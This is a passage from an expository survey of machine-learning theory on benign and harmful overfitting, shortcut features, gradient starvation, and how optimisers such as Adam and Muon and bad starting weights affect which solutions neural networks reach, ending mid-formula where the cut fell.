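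The same condition can also apply to a more complicated rule. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, built the signal from two perpendicular parts, a and b. The label is +1 if the parts have the same sign (a + b or −a − b) and −1 if they have opposite signs. Neither part alone predicts the label, and every linear model is right exactly half the time. Yet when the four signals are not too close in direction, the network succeeds or fails under the same condition on n‖μ‖⁴ and σ_p⁴d that earlier work found for linear logistic regression on data a linear model can learn. In this family of problems, the more complicated rule raises the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

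### Between benign and catastrophic

Real networks trained on wrong labels usually do worse than these theorems guarantee. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their error as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing, and tempered if it settles in between. "Harmful" in the theorems above covers both tempered and catastrophic overfitting.

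The simplest tempered method gives each new input the label of its nearest training example. If 10% of the training labels are wrong and the classes are otherwise clearly separated, it copies a wrong label about 10% of the time, however many examples there are. Each wrong label affects only the inputs nearest to it, but together these inputs always make up a tenth of the space.

Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, using between 5,000 and 40,000 images and flipping up to half of the training labels. Networks that fitted all their labels made more mistakes on correctly labeled test images when more training labels were wrong. Adding training images lowered the error only to a level that depended on the share of wrong labels. The same happened with a small network on a trivial task with ten-dimensional inputs whose true label was always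 +1. On house-number images, networks came close to benign behaviour when training stopped at the best moment, but not when it continued until they fitted every label.

These results and the theorems describe different limits, so they don't contradict each other. Kou and colleagues require the number of dimensions to exceed the square of the number of examples, so a new input is almost never close to a memorised one. Mallinar and colleagues keep the task fixed and add examples, as people do in practice, which brings new inputs closer and closer to memorised ones.

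They also have a formula that connects the two for kernel regression, which predicts a number from an input's similarity to the training inputs and describes certain infinitely wide networks. For the kernel that corresponds to ReLU networks, with inputs spread over a d-dimensional surface and noise of variance σ² in the training targets, the squared error approaches σ²(1 + 1/d) when the model fits every target exactly. The lowest possible error is σ², so the excess is 10% in ten dimensions and 0.1% in a thousand. Overfitting therefore becomes more benign as the dimension rises. The formula uses approximations from physics, but it agreed with their simulations.

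They tested image datasets of moderate size and left open whether networks overfit benignly on some realistic tasks. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* cites controlled studies in which language models generalised well even after memorising noisy parts of their data. A model can generalise well without approaching the lowest possible error, so the overfitting in these models could still be tempered.

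### Common features and rare ones

So far every example has contained the same signal. In the model by Shen and colleagues, each example contains one of several true features, all of length 1. Their activation function raises small responses roughly to a power q, where q is at least 3, and is roughly linear for large responses.

Suppose feature k appears in a share ρₖ of the n examples. Only those examples push it, so it takes about 1/(σ₀^(q−2)ρₖ) units of training time to learn. If the noise has length σ_ξ, memorising an example takes about n/(σ₀^(q−2)σ_ξ^q). Comparing the two gives a cut-off frequency:

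the network learns feature k if ρₖ is well above σ_ξ^q/n, and memorises the examples that carry it if ρₖ is well below.

The features have length 1, so σ_ξ = 1/SNR. The cut-off is therefore the earlier rule, n·SNR^q > 1, with n replaced by nρₖ, the number of examples that contain the feature.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, of which 950 show the animal from the side and 50 from behind, with q = 3 and an SNR of 0.2. The network then needs about 125 examples to learn a feature. It learns the side view and memorises the noise in the 50 rear views, so its training error is zero. On new photographs it gets the side views right and guesses on the rear views, for an error of about 2.5%. The network appears to have generalised well, and only a separate test on rear views would reveal the problem. With more than about 2,500 photographs from the same source, the training set would include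 over 125 rear views and the network would learn them too.

If a view appears in only one photograph, then nρₖ = 1, so the network learns it only if the SNR is above 1, meaning the true feature is larger in the input than the noise. This threshold quantifies Feldman's coupling condition, under which fitting a lone example also helps with similar new ones.

Shen and colleagues prove a version of this in which one feature is common and all the others are below the cut-off. When the network first fits every training example by a clear margin, it has learned none of the rare features, and it misclassifies close to half of the new examples that carry them. The proof doesn't rule out that the network learns these features if training goes on much longer, though the gradients are small by then.

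The number of examples per feature can matter more than the total number of examples. In an experiment with a small convolutional network, Shen and colleagues placed a true feature at one of 15 positions in each input. They trained on a set with all positions about equally common, then added many examples with the feature at a single position. The network trained on the larger set did no better on a balanced test set, and sometimes did worse. The added examples helped only when the noise was very large, because the balanced set was then too small for the network to learn the feature at any position. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, can even out how often each feature appears.

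### Would a linear model do better?

A comparison with a linear model shows that the cut-off comes partly from the activation function. Shen and colleagues consider the simplest linear model, whose weights are the same kind of average that let 10,000 small coincidences add up earlier. It recognises feature k when ρₖ is above σ_ξ²/√(nd). With 1,000 examples, a million dimensions and an SNR of 0.2, this threshold is a frequency of about 0.08%, compared with 12.5% for the network. The linear model can therefore learn a feature that occurs in ten of the 1,000 photographs, whereas the network would memorise all ten.

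If there is only one true feature, ρₖ is 1 and the linear condition becomes n·d·SNR⁴ > 1, the same as for the ReLU network of Kou and colleagues. The disadvantage therefore comes from activation functions that suppress small responses. An ordinary example is a ReLU that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and Shen and colleagues chose a smooth version of it.

Suppressing small responses also has an advantage. Suppose an input has 100 patches. One contains the true feature at size 1, another contains noise, and the other 98 each contain a faint copy of size 0.05 that points to the wrong class. A linear model adds them up and gets 1 − 98 × 0.05 = −3.9, so it predicts the wrong class. A network that cubes each response before adding gets 1 − 98 × 0.05³ = 0.99, so the faint copies hardly matter. Shen and colleagues prove that a linear model can't reach a low test error on data of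 this kind, while their network can if the features are balanced. However, the same suppression makes the network slow to learn rare true features.

### Changing the update rule

The advantage of a shared signal depends on how the learner turns gradients into steps. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. With small steps, it behaves much like a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount η.

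*Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can reverse the outcome. Each example again has one patch of signal and one of noise, but the signal occupies a single coordinate and the noise is spread over s coordinates chosen at random for each example. The noise patch also contains a faint copy of the signal with the wrong sign.

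Suppose the signal coordinate has size 1 and the noise has 100 coordinates with standard deviation 0.1. Both have length 1, so the SNR is 1. With 200 examples and q = 3, n·SNR³ is 200, and under plain gradient descent the network learns the signal long before it memorises anything. Under the sign rule, one step changes the filter's response to the signal by η, because only one weight is involved. The same step changes its response to an example's noise by η times the sum of the noise's absolute values, which is about 8η, so the noise response grows about eight times as fast as the signal response.

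The number of examples no longer affects the comparison between signal and noise. Two hundred examples that push the signal's weight in the same direction make its gradient larger, but the sign rule ignores the gradient's size and moves that weight no further than any other. A noise coordinate that affects only one example also gets a full step. The result therefore depends on the summed absolute values of signal and noise, rather than on their lengths as in plain gradient descent, which favours whichever is spread over more coordinates. If the true feature is spread widely and the noise is confined to a few coordinates, the sign rule should favour the feature.

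Once the network fits its examples through the noise patch, the faint reversed copy of the signal in that patch also dominates the gradient for the signal coordinate and pushes it the wrong way. Zou and colleagues prove that both methods reach zero training error, but that the error on new data is close to zero for gradient descent and at least about 50% for Adam. In their simulation, with 200 training examples and 1,000 dimensions, gradient descent made no test errors, while Adam got 88.4% of the test examples wrong. This is worse than guessing because Adam had learned the signal backwards. The proof assumes that examples share almost no noise coordinates, but each one occurred in about 20 examples in the simulation, so the effect can occur even when examples share some noise.

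Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, does not undo the fit to noise in this model. By the time the penalty matters, the filters already point towards the noise, and the penalty only shrinks them. In a problem with a single best solution, such as a linear model with weight decay, both methods reach that solution. The choice of method matters here because several solutions fit the data, and the early steps determine which one the network reaches.

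Zou and colleagues designed these data to separate the two methods, so the result doesn't mean that Adam memorises more in general. They analysed a version that uses the whole training set at every step. They also note that Adam often does better than stochastic gradient descent on language data, which their model doesn't represent.

### How far the rules reach

The thresholds are useful mainly for showing which quantities matter and in what direction, because their conditions are far from ordinary practice. With q = 3, Cao and colleagues need d to be at least of order m⁴n⁴. For 1,000 examples and ten filters per class, that is 10¹⁶ numbers in each patch, so the theorem does not cover the table for that case, which only illustrates the formula. The proof needs so many dimensions mainly to keep the noise in different examples almost perpendicular, which makes it possible to track each ρᵢ separately.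 The small simulations by Kou and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues suggest that the behaviour itself occurs in far fewer dimensions.

These networks all have two layers, and only the first is trained. The signal is also in its own patch, so the network doesn't need to separate a cow from the grass it stands on or build a complicated feature out of simpler ones. Deeper networks do both, and how quickly they can build a feature may matter as much as the feature's size.

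The theorems also don't cover a feature that predicts the label only slightly better than chance, since Kou and colleagues require the share of flipped labels to be below a small constant. Suppose the signal agrees with the label 55% of the time. Early in training, 55% of the examples push γ up and 45% push it down, so the net push is a tenth of what it would be if the signal always agreed. By the rough calculation for q = 3, the case with 1,000 examples and an SNR of 0.2 would then score 0.8 instead of 8, and the signal would go from well ahead of the noise to slightly behind it.

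The noise in these models is drawn afresh for every example, so each ρᵢ grows slowly because only one example contributes to it. Shen and colleagues sketch what happens when the same spurious pattern appears in many examples, mostly with one label. Many examples then contribute to the pattern's growth, as they do for a true feature, and that growth depends on how much more often the pattern appears with that label than with the other.

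## Why can an easy shortcut beat a feature that predicts better?

When many examples push a network towards both a shortcut and a true feature, whichever is easier to compute can grow faster, even if it is wrong more often.

### One input against two

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. This is a version of the XOR rule that Meng and colleagues also studied. The rule is always right, but neither number predicts the label by itself. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, called the minority group. The remaining d − 3 numbers are noise.

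The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers. Every step uses a new batch of examples, so no example repeats and memorising them doesn't help.

A hidden unit has a weight on each input and an output weight, a, whose sign determines which class the unit's activation counts toward. Averaged over the examples, the first step changes the unit's weight on the shortcut by an amount proportional to a(1/2 − λ), which is a clear push. The examples push its weights on the first two inputs, which determine the true rule, up as often as down unless the unit already responds to the right combination of them. Random starting weights give it a slight response of this kind, but the noise inputs mostly mask it. The resulting push is smaller than the push on the shortcut weight by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 with 10,000 inputs.

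Training then goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight, so the two reinforce each other. In the second, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights for the true rule can also grow exponentially, but they have had a much smaller push and remain tiny. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction on almost every input is the value of the shortcut.

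The third phase takes up most of the training. In this phase, the shortcut slows the learning of the true rule, because an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. That probability starts at 50% for every example. Once the network uses the shortcut to predict majority examples with 99% confidence, each of them contributes only a fiftieth as much as before. The network could have learned the XOR rule from these examples, since they obey it too, but it already predicts them correctly. The minority examples still have large errors, but there are very few of them.

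The main theorem bounds the network's accuracy after about log(d)/η steps, where η is the step size. With high probability, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, for some constant C. These accuracies tend to 1 and 0 as d grows. The minority accuracy is far below 50% because the network follows the shortcut, which gives the wrong answer on every minority example. An earlier analysis showed that the same kind of network learns XOR in about this many steps when there is no shortcut.

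The proof requires λ to be far below 1/log d, so the minority group's share of the data must shrink toward zero as d grows. Under this condition, the majority examples together increase the shortcut's weight more than the minority examples decrease it, even though the majority examples' errors are small. The theorem also does not cover what would happen if training continued much longer.

### When the minority is larger

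If the minority is a fixed share of the data, the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in it equals the shortcut's accuracy, for example 90% when λ is 10%. At that point, the majority's push to strengthen the shortcut balances the minority's push to weaken it. Both groups still push the network towards the true rule, with a combined strength proportional to 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 at the start of training.

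LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this case with a simplified model of a single unit. If γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), the weight for the true rule grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ and catches up with the shortcut after a time of

ln(√γ / starting weight) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ).

The table applies these formulas to a starting weight of 0.01.

| Minority share | Push towards the true rule, compared with the start | Time to catch up, compared with a 10% minority |
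|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 1 |
| 1% | 4% | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 32 |

The evidence from full networks is preliminary. In simulations with 100 inputs, the true rule stayed suppressed when the minority was 10% of the data, but with a large enough minority, several units learned it after about 500 steps. The network then divided into units that computed the true rule and units that still computed the shortcut.

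Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had found a similar pattern in experiments. They mostly used parities as features, which are products of several ±1 inputs, and made a feature harder to learn by including more inputs. Simpler shortcuts delayed the true feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the true feature slowed learning noticeably. Making the shortcut more reliable had little effect until its reliability passed a threshold, after which the delay rose sharply. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the true feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. With a limited training set, the delay led to worse final performance.

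So a network that keeps seeing new minority examples may rely on a shortcut for a very long time and still be able to unlearn it. Its errors on those examples remain until it learns something that fits them.

### Gradient starvation

The mechanism in the third phase is not limited to the XOR problem. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it gradient starvation, for cases where a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one in the same class. When one feature is enough to fit an example, learning that feature shrinks the example's error, and with it the example's contribution to learning other features.

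In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. When the crescents overlapped slightly from left to right, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary between them. When the researchers moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, Adam and a different architecture all failed to make it use the vertical coordinate.

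They also proved a version of this for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their weights. The analysis splits the training data into independent directions, which serve as the features, each with a strength s. Let z₂ be the trained network's response to the second feature. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

meaning that making the first feature stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to the second. For two features, this holds whenever the first is stronger and some examples contain both. If each feature occurred only in its own examples, neither would affect the other. The result describes the end of training with weight decay, so starvation can change the final solution as well as the order of learning. The proof assumes only a small overlap between the two features, but the paper also reports the effect in ordinary networks.

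Starvation is harmful only if the network learns the wrong feature first. In the model by Cao and colleagues, a network that learned the signal quickly had almost no error left to drive the memorisation of noise. *Gradient Starvation* likewise argues that starvation guards against overfitting when the dominant feature also works on new examples.

### Trading accuracy for availability

XOR combines two inputs, which makes it hard for a network to learn. A feature can also be hard to learn just because it is small. Hermann and colleagues measured how much predictivity a network gives up to use a feature that is easier to extract.

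In the researchers' data, the true feature was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was right no more often than that, but it could be many times larger. The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. The researchers therefore subtracted an ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's reliance on it. The resulting bias can range from −1 to 1, and one network reached 0.53.

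Linear models showed little bias toward the shortcut, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. When the shortcut predicted correctly 85% of the time and was 64 times as large as the true feature, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones.

In a theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer ReLU networks, each feature has a size a and a number μ that increases with its accuracy, and the network depends more on the feature with the larger product aμ. The value of μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time, 1.04 for 85%, and 0.52 for 70%. By this rule, a shortcut with 85% accuracy has more influence than the 90% feature once it is 1.24 times as large, and one with 70% accuracy does once it is 2.4 times as large. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the rule comes from an approximation for tightly clustered data and doesn't give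 the strength of the preference.

Their experiments with objects of different sizes in images supported the same conclusion. In Waterbirds, the researchers made the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, covering parts of the background and removing the background's colour each reduced the problem.

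Linear models can also depend on a shortcut if training favours small weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression in which the target depends only on the true feature and random noise. The fitted model does not rely on the shortcut on average when there are more examples than weights and no penalty on the size of the weights, but it does when a penalty is added.

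For example, suppose the target equals the true feature, and the shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with it but is three times as large. With unlimited data and no penalty, regression gives the true feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. If we add a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights, the weights become 0.44 and 0.14. Since the shortcut is three times as large, the two features now have almost equal influence on the prediction. The penalty favors the larger feature because it needs a smaller weight to have the same effect.

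Choosing the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data doesn't solve this. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this penalty lies in a range where increasing it further would increase reliance on the shortcut. They also show that in a random-features model, which trains only the last layer of a network, having many more weights than examples has the same effect as a larger penalty.

### A shortcut for the majority and noise for the rest

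A network can use both kinds of spurious feature to fit a fixed training set. In the simulation by Bayat and colleagues, the network fitted most examples with the shortcut and memorised the noise in the exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues found signs of this when they varied the size of their models. They gave minority examples extra weight in the loss to make up for their small number. The table shows each model's error on new examples from the group where it had the highest error.

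| Data | Best small model | Models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in celebrity portraits | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | About 55% |

Only the large models could fit every training example. They had lower average error on new data than the small models but did far worse on the minority. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

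Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models favour the solution that requires less memorisation. Their simulated data contain 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority group. The shortcut attribute is almost perfectly visible in the input, while the true feature is so noisy that it identifies the label only about 84% of the time. A model that follows the shortcut therefore has to memorise about 300 examples, compared with about 480 for a model that follows the true feature. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the shortcut or made the groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group as well.

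In this case the shortcut is right more often than the true feature in the training data. The true feature is better only because it works equally well in every group.

### Comparing the weights

Sagawa and colleagues expressed this idea for linear models as a comparison of weight sizes. When a linear model can fit all its training examples, gradient descent on the usual classification loss approaches the solution with the smallest weights that gives every example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Counting minority examples more heavily in the loss doesn't change this solution, which explains why doing so failed to help the large models.

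With enough noise features, a linear model can memorise an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise to the weights, which hardly changes the other examples' scores. If each example's noise has squared length S, raising one example's score by r this way adds r²/S to the squared length of the weights.

Suppose S is 1 and ten of the 1,000 examples are in the minority. The shortcut is +1 or −1, and a weight of 1 on it gives every majority example the required score. That weight adds 1 to the squared length. Each minority example gets a score of −1 and must be raised by 2, which adds 4. The total squared length is 1 + 10 × 4 = 41.

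If the model instead uses a true feature equal to the label plus noise of standard deviation 1, about two thirds of the examples need some memorisation to reach a score of 1. Even with the best weight, the total is about 463, more than ten times the total for the shortcut. The true feature gives the smaller total only if the minority makes up more than about 13% of the data.

Sagawa and colleagues prove the general form of this comparison. With the shortcut, the squared length is at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min/S, where n_min is the number of minority examples. With only the true feature, it is at least a multiple of n/S, where n is the total number of training examples. They also extend the argument to models that mix the two features, and show that the error on the worst group is at least two thirds if the minority is at most one example in 2,001, the shortcut is nearly noiseless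 and there are enough noise features. In the same setting, a model without noise features has a worst-group error below one quarter when it is trained on a very large dataset with extra weight on the minority.

### Why the exceptions no longer help

A true feature can lose in this way even if it fits every example perfectly, as it did in that simulation. Bayat and colleagues also prove this for linear models trained on large datasets. If the noise is enough to tell all the examples apart, and the shortcut is large enough for the model to learn it first, the model almost always follows the shortcut on new examples. Without the noise, the model has to use the true feature, because no weight on the shortcut can fit both groups.

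Comparing the weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the true feature has size 1, the shortcut has size 5 and agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 examples, and each example has 10,000 noise features with standard deviation 1. The noise in each example then has a squared length of about 10,000.

| Solution | Squared length of the weights |
|---|---|
| True feature alone | 1 |
| Shortcut, with 100 memorised exceptions | 0.08 |

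In the second solution, a weight of 0.2 on the shortcut contributes 0.04, and memorising 100 examples at 4/10,000 each contributes another 0.04. The solution with the smallest possible weights combines the shortcut, the true feature and memorisation, but the shortcut influences the score about ten times as much as the true feature. This model would be wrong on about 99% of new minority examples.

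This also explains why the outcome differs from Qiu and colleagues' experiments, where the true feature won even against a shortcut with 99% accuracy. Their network received new minority examples at every step, so memorising old ones would not have reduced the error on the next batch. A network that sees the same few exceptions repeatedly can memorise them, and their errors then no longer push it towards the true feature.

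The evidence from real photographs is less direct. If a network has zero training error but high error on new minority examples, it fitted the minority examples in its training set in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones, but the error rates don't show which details of the images it used.

### Does another optimiser avoid the shortcut?

If shortcuts win because they grow faster, an optimiser that evens out growth rates might help. Adam does this to some extent. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on points in a plane. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. Horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends and uses both coordinates.

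Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient descent makes every hidden unit point along the horizontal axis, which gives a straight boundary. The sign rule, the simplified form of Adam described earlier, also learns the vertical coordinate, because a small gradient doesn't slow it down. Its boundary is therefore bent, and under certain conditions on the clusters it makes fewer errors. The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. In experiments with ordinary training on six datasets with shortcuts, including Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits, Adam outperformed SGD. The researchers say they are not arguing that one method is always better.

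Adam boosts features with small gradients. This helps when those features are true, but Zou and colleagues had shown that it can also make Adam memorise noise that gradient descent would have ignored.

Muon, a newer optimiser used to train some large language models, evens out growth in a different way. The gradient for a whole matrix of weights can be split into independent directions, each with its own size. Muon keeps the directions but makes their sizes roughly equal. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) tested it on images that combined a handwritten digit, which was the shortcut, with a photograph containing the true feature. Muon learned the photographs faster and did better on the worst group, while SGD relied on the digits. On the celebrity portraits and a dataset of sentence pairs, Muon and a related method, Shampoo, consistently beat SGD on the worst group.

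Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that this advantage depends on the data. They start from a two-layer network without nonlinear units, where a feature of strength s that begins at a small value σ₀ grows under gradient descent as

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

Gradient descent learns features one after another, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them together. If two features have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, gradient descent has learned 98% of the stronger one by time 1.5 but only 2% of the weaker one. Under a simplified Muon, both features grow as t² until they reach full strength, which the weaker one does at time 1 and the stronger one at time 2.

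To test this on a nonlinear network, the researchers added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit and chose its position according to the label, so both the digit and the pixel predicted the label in every training image. They measured reliance on the pixel by moving it to the position for a different digit. With the pixel at its standard brightness, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. A longer run of 100 passes through the data did not change SGD's result.

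They then varied the brightness of the pixel and compared the best accuracy that each network reached on images without it. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the pixel was then the weaker feature and SGD learned the digit first, while Muon learned both together. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because SGD then learned the shortcut first. The pattern was similar when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, and in those tests a bright pixel reduced accuracy less with Adam and Muon than with SGD.

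The networks were small, and the comparison used each one at its best point in training. Someone who didn't already suspect the pixel would have no images without it, so they couldn't tell when to stop training.

The researchers also found a case where learning everything at once led to memorisation instead of a shared rule. A linear network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but it saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. With SGD it learned one common representation and handled the unseen combinations correctly. With the simplified Muon it fitted the 14 combinations separately and failed on most of the others. Under gradient descent, a representation that serves many combinations grows faster because they all contribute to its updates, but equalising the sizes of the updates removes that advantage. A similar contrast appeared in a small transformer,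 the type of network behind language models, but SGD also failed to find the shared rule when the researchers changed the loss function or added standard components such as layer normalisation.

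## Can training push a network to fit noise when it would otherwise generalise?

A network can fit its training data even when there is no real pattern to learn. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. This removed every true feature and every shortcut, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising the images. They kept the same training settings as for the true labels. The table shows the results without weight decay or data augmentation.

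| Network | True labels, test accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began fitting them sooner than randomly labelled photographs, possibly because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of cats do. When only some labels were random, networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

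These results prove that the networks can memorise a whole dataset. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, networks that could express only simple rules would have made many training errors on random labels. Limited capacity therefore can't be why the same networks do well on real labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the result shows only that guarantees based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks can't generalise.

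The same architecture fits true and random labels in different ways, so the results do not show that networks memorise when the labels are real. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the comparison with three kinds of network and examined their weights. With true labels, the inner layers had low rank, meaning they acted mainly along a few independent directions. With random labels, the rank was much higher.

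Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the usual precautions against overfitting help. Inception reached 89.1% on the true labels with weight decay and data augmentation, only 3.3 points more than without them. They concluded that such regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

### Starting from memorised noise

A network can fit the true labels perfectly and still do badly on new images. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) produced such networks in two stages in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*.

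In the first stage, the researchers made several copies of every training image, set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave each copy its own random label. Two nearly identical pictures of the same cat could therefore have different labels, and a network could fit both only by using details such as which pixels were missing. They trained a network on these copies, starting from ordinary random weights, until it got every label right or stopped improving. In the second stage, they kept the weights and trained on the original images with the true labels.

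They did this with four convolutional architectures (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the larger CINIC-10, and a reduced version of ImageNet with about 123,000 small images. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Plain SGD means SGD without data augmentation, a weight penalty or momentum (adding part of the previous step to each new one). Training accuracy was essentially 100% in every case.

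| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from memorised noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Weight penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

In the first row, both runs use the same architecture, true-label data, loss and training method. Only the starting weights differ, yet test accuracy changes by 29 points. The loss on the training data alone therefore does not determine which solution SGD reaches. Across the other architectures and datasets, the bad start lowered test accuracy by up to 40 points, with the largest drop on CIFAR-100. Making more copies in the first stage lowered it further, quickly at first and then more slowly. Training accuracy rose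 about as fast from both starts.

Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score roughly measures how much each network memorised. Averaged over the training set, it equals training accuracy minus accuracy on examples left out of training. It is therefore about 0.15 for the network trained from the random start and 0.44 for the one trained from the bad start. But the second network's 56% accuracy on left-out examples is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so it had also learned some real features.

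### How far the weights moved

Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the starting weights W₁ and the final weights W₂ as

‖W₁ − W₂‖ / ‖W₂‖.

Plain SGD moved about 0.9 from a random start to fit the true labels, but typically only about 0.2 from the memorised start. It therefore fitted the true labels by slightly adjusting a network that had memorised noise. DenseNet40 moved further than the other networks, between 0.35 and 0.54, and also lost less accuracy.

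A smaller example, with two well-separated clusters of 50 training points each, shows what such an adjustment can look like. From a random start, the network learned a boundary midway between the clusters. When it had first memorised random labels, it learned a needlessly winding boundary that ran close to some of the points.

Solutions that memorise noise are about as close to a random start as those that generalise. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the distance from the random start was 0.95 to the network that fitted the true labels and 0.87 to the one that fitted random labels. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain why SGD finds the solution that generalises. Growth rates are a more likely explanation, since shared features usually outgrow the details of single images when the starting weights are small and random. A network that has already memorised every image responds strongly to those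 details when further training begins, so it can correct its answers without learning much that is new.

With augmentation, a weight penalty and momentum together, ResNet18 moved 12.4 from the memorised start. That number exaggerates the movement, because the penalty shrinks the final weights and the formula divides by their length. The test accuracies are better evidence that the network escaped the bad start.

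### What gets a network out

Liu and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought, because it changes which solutions SGD can find as well as which it prefers at the end. This is compatible with the small gain from regularisation that Zhang and colleagues measured, since their networks started from random weights and so had no bad starting point to escape.

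Momentum doesn't fit this explanation well. It doesn't penalise complicated models or change the loss, yet it cut the gap from 29 points to 0.2 by itself. However, with the setting of 0.9 used here, it makes steps in a steady direction grow to ten times their usual size. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that unusual learning rates might also help plain SGD escape a bad start, and they used standard schedules to exclude that effect from their comparison.

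Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe how larger weights can reduce the effective step size. If multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves a network's outputs unchanged, gradient descent with learning rate η behaves as if the rate were η/‖W‖² and the weights had length 1. Doubling the weights cuts the effective rate to a quarter. Many image networks have this property approximately, because they rescale their internal signals. In the ResNet50 experiments by Liu and colleagues, plain SGD produced larger weights from the memorised start than from the random one. A weight penalty could then help partly by shrinking the weights, which restores larger effective steps. Augmentation probably works differently, because cropping and flipping the images keeps changing the details that the network has memorised.

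Later papers used the same kind of start to test other training methods. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) began with a network that had reached zero training loss but 48% test accuracy after training that included fixed random labels. Ordinary SGD would stay there, because the gradient vanishes for every example. SGD with fresh random label noise at each step, which the network couldn't memorise, got within 1% of the accuracy that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start. *Monge SAM* (2025) also started from a ResNet-18 with 48% test accuracy and used a learning rate small enough to keep ordinary SGD close to its starting point. Sharpness-aware minimisation still reached networks that predicted better.

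### Objectives that reward wrong answers

Researchers had earlier produced poor solutions by changing the training objective. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, added an "attack set" of wrongly labelled images and minimised

average loss on the training set + γ × average loss on the attack set,

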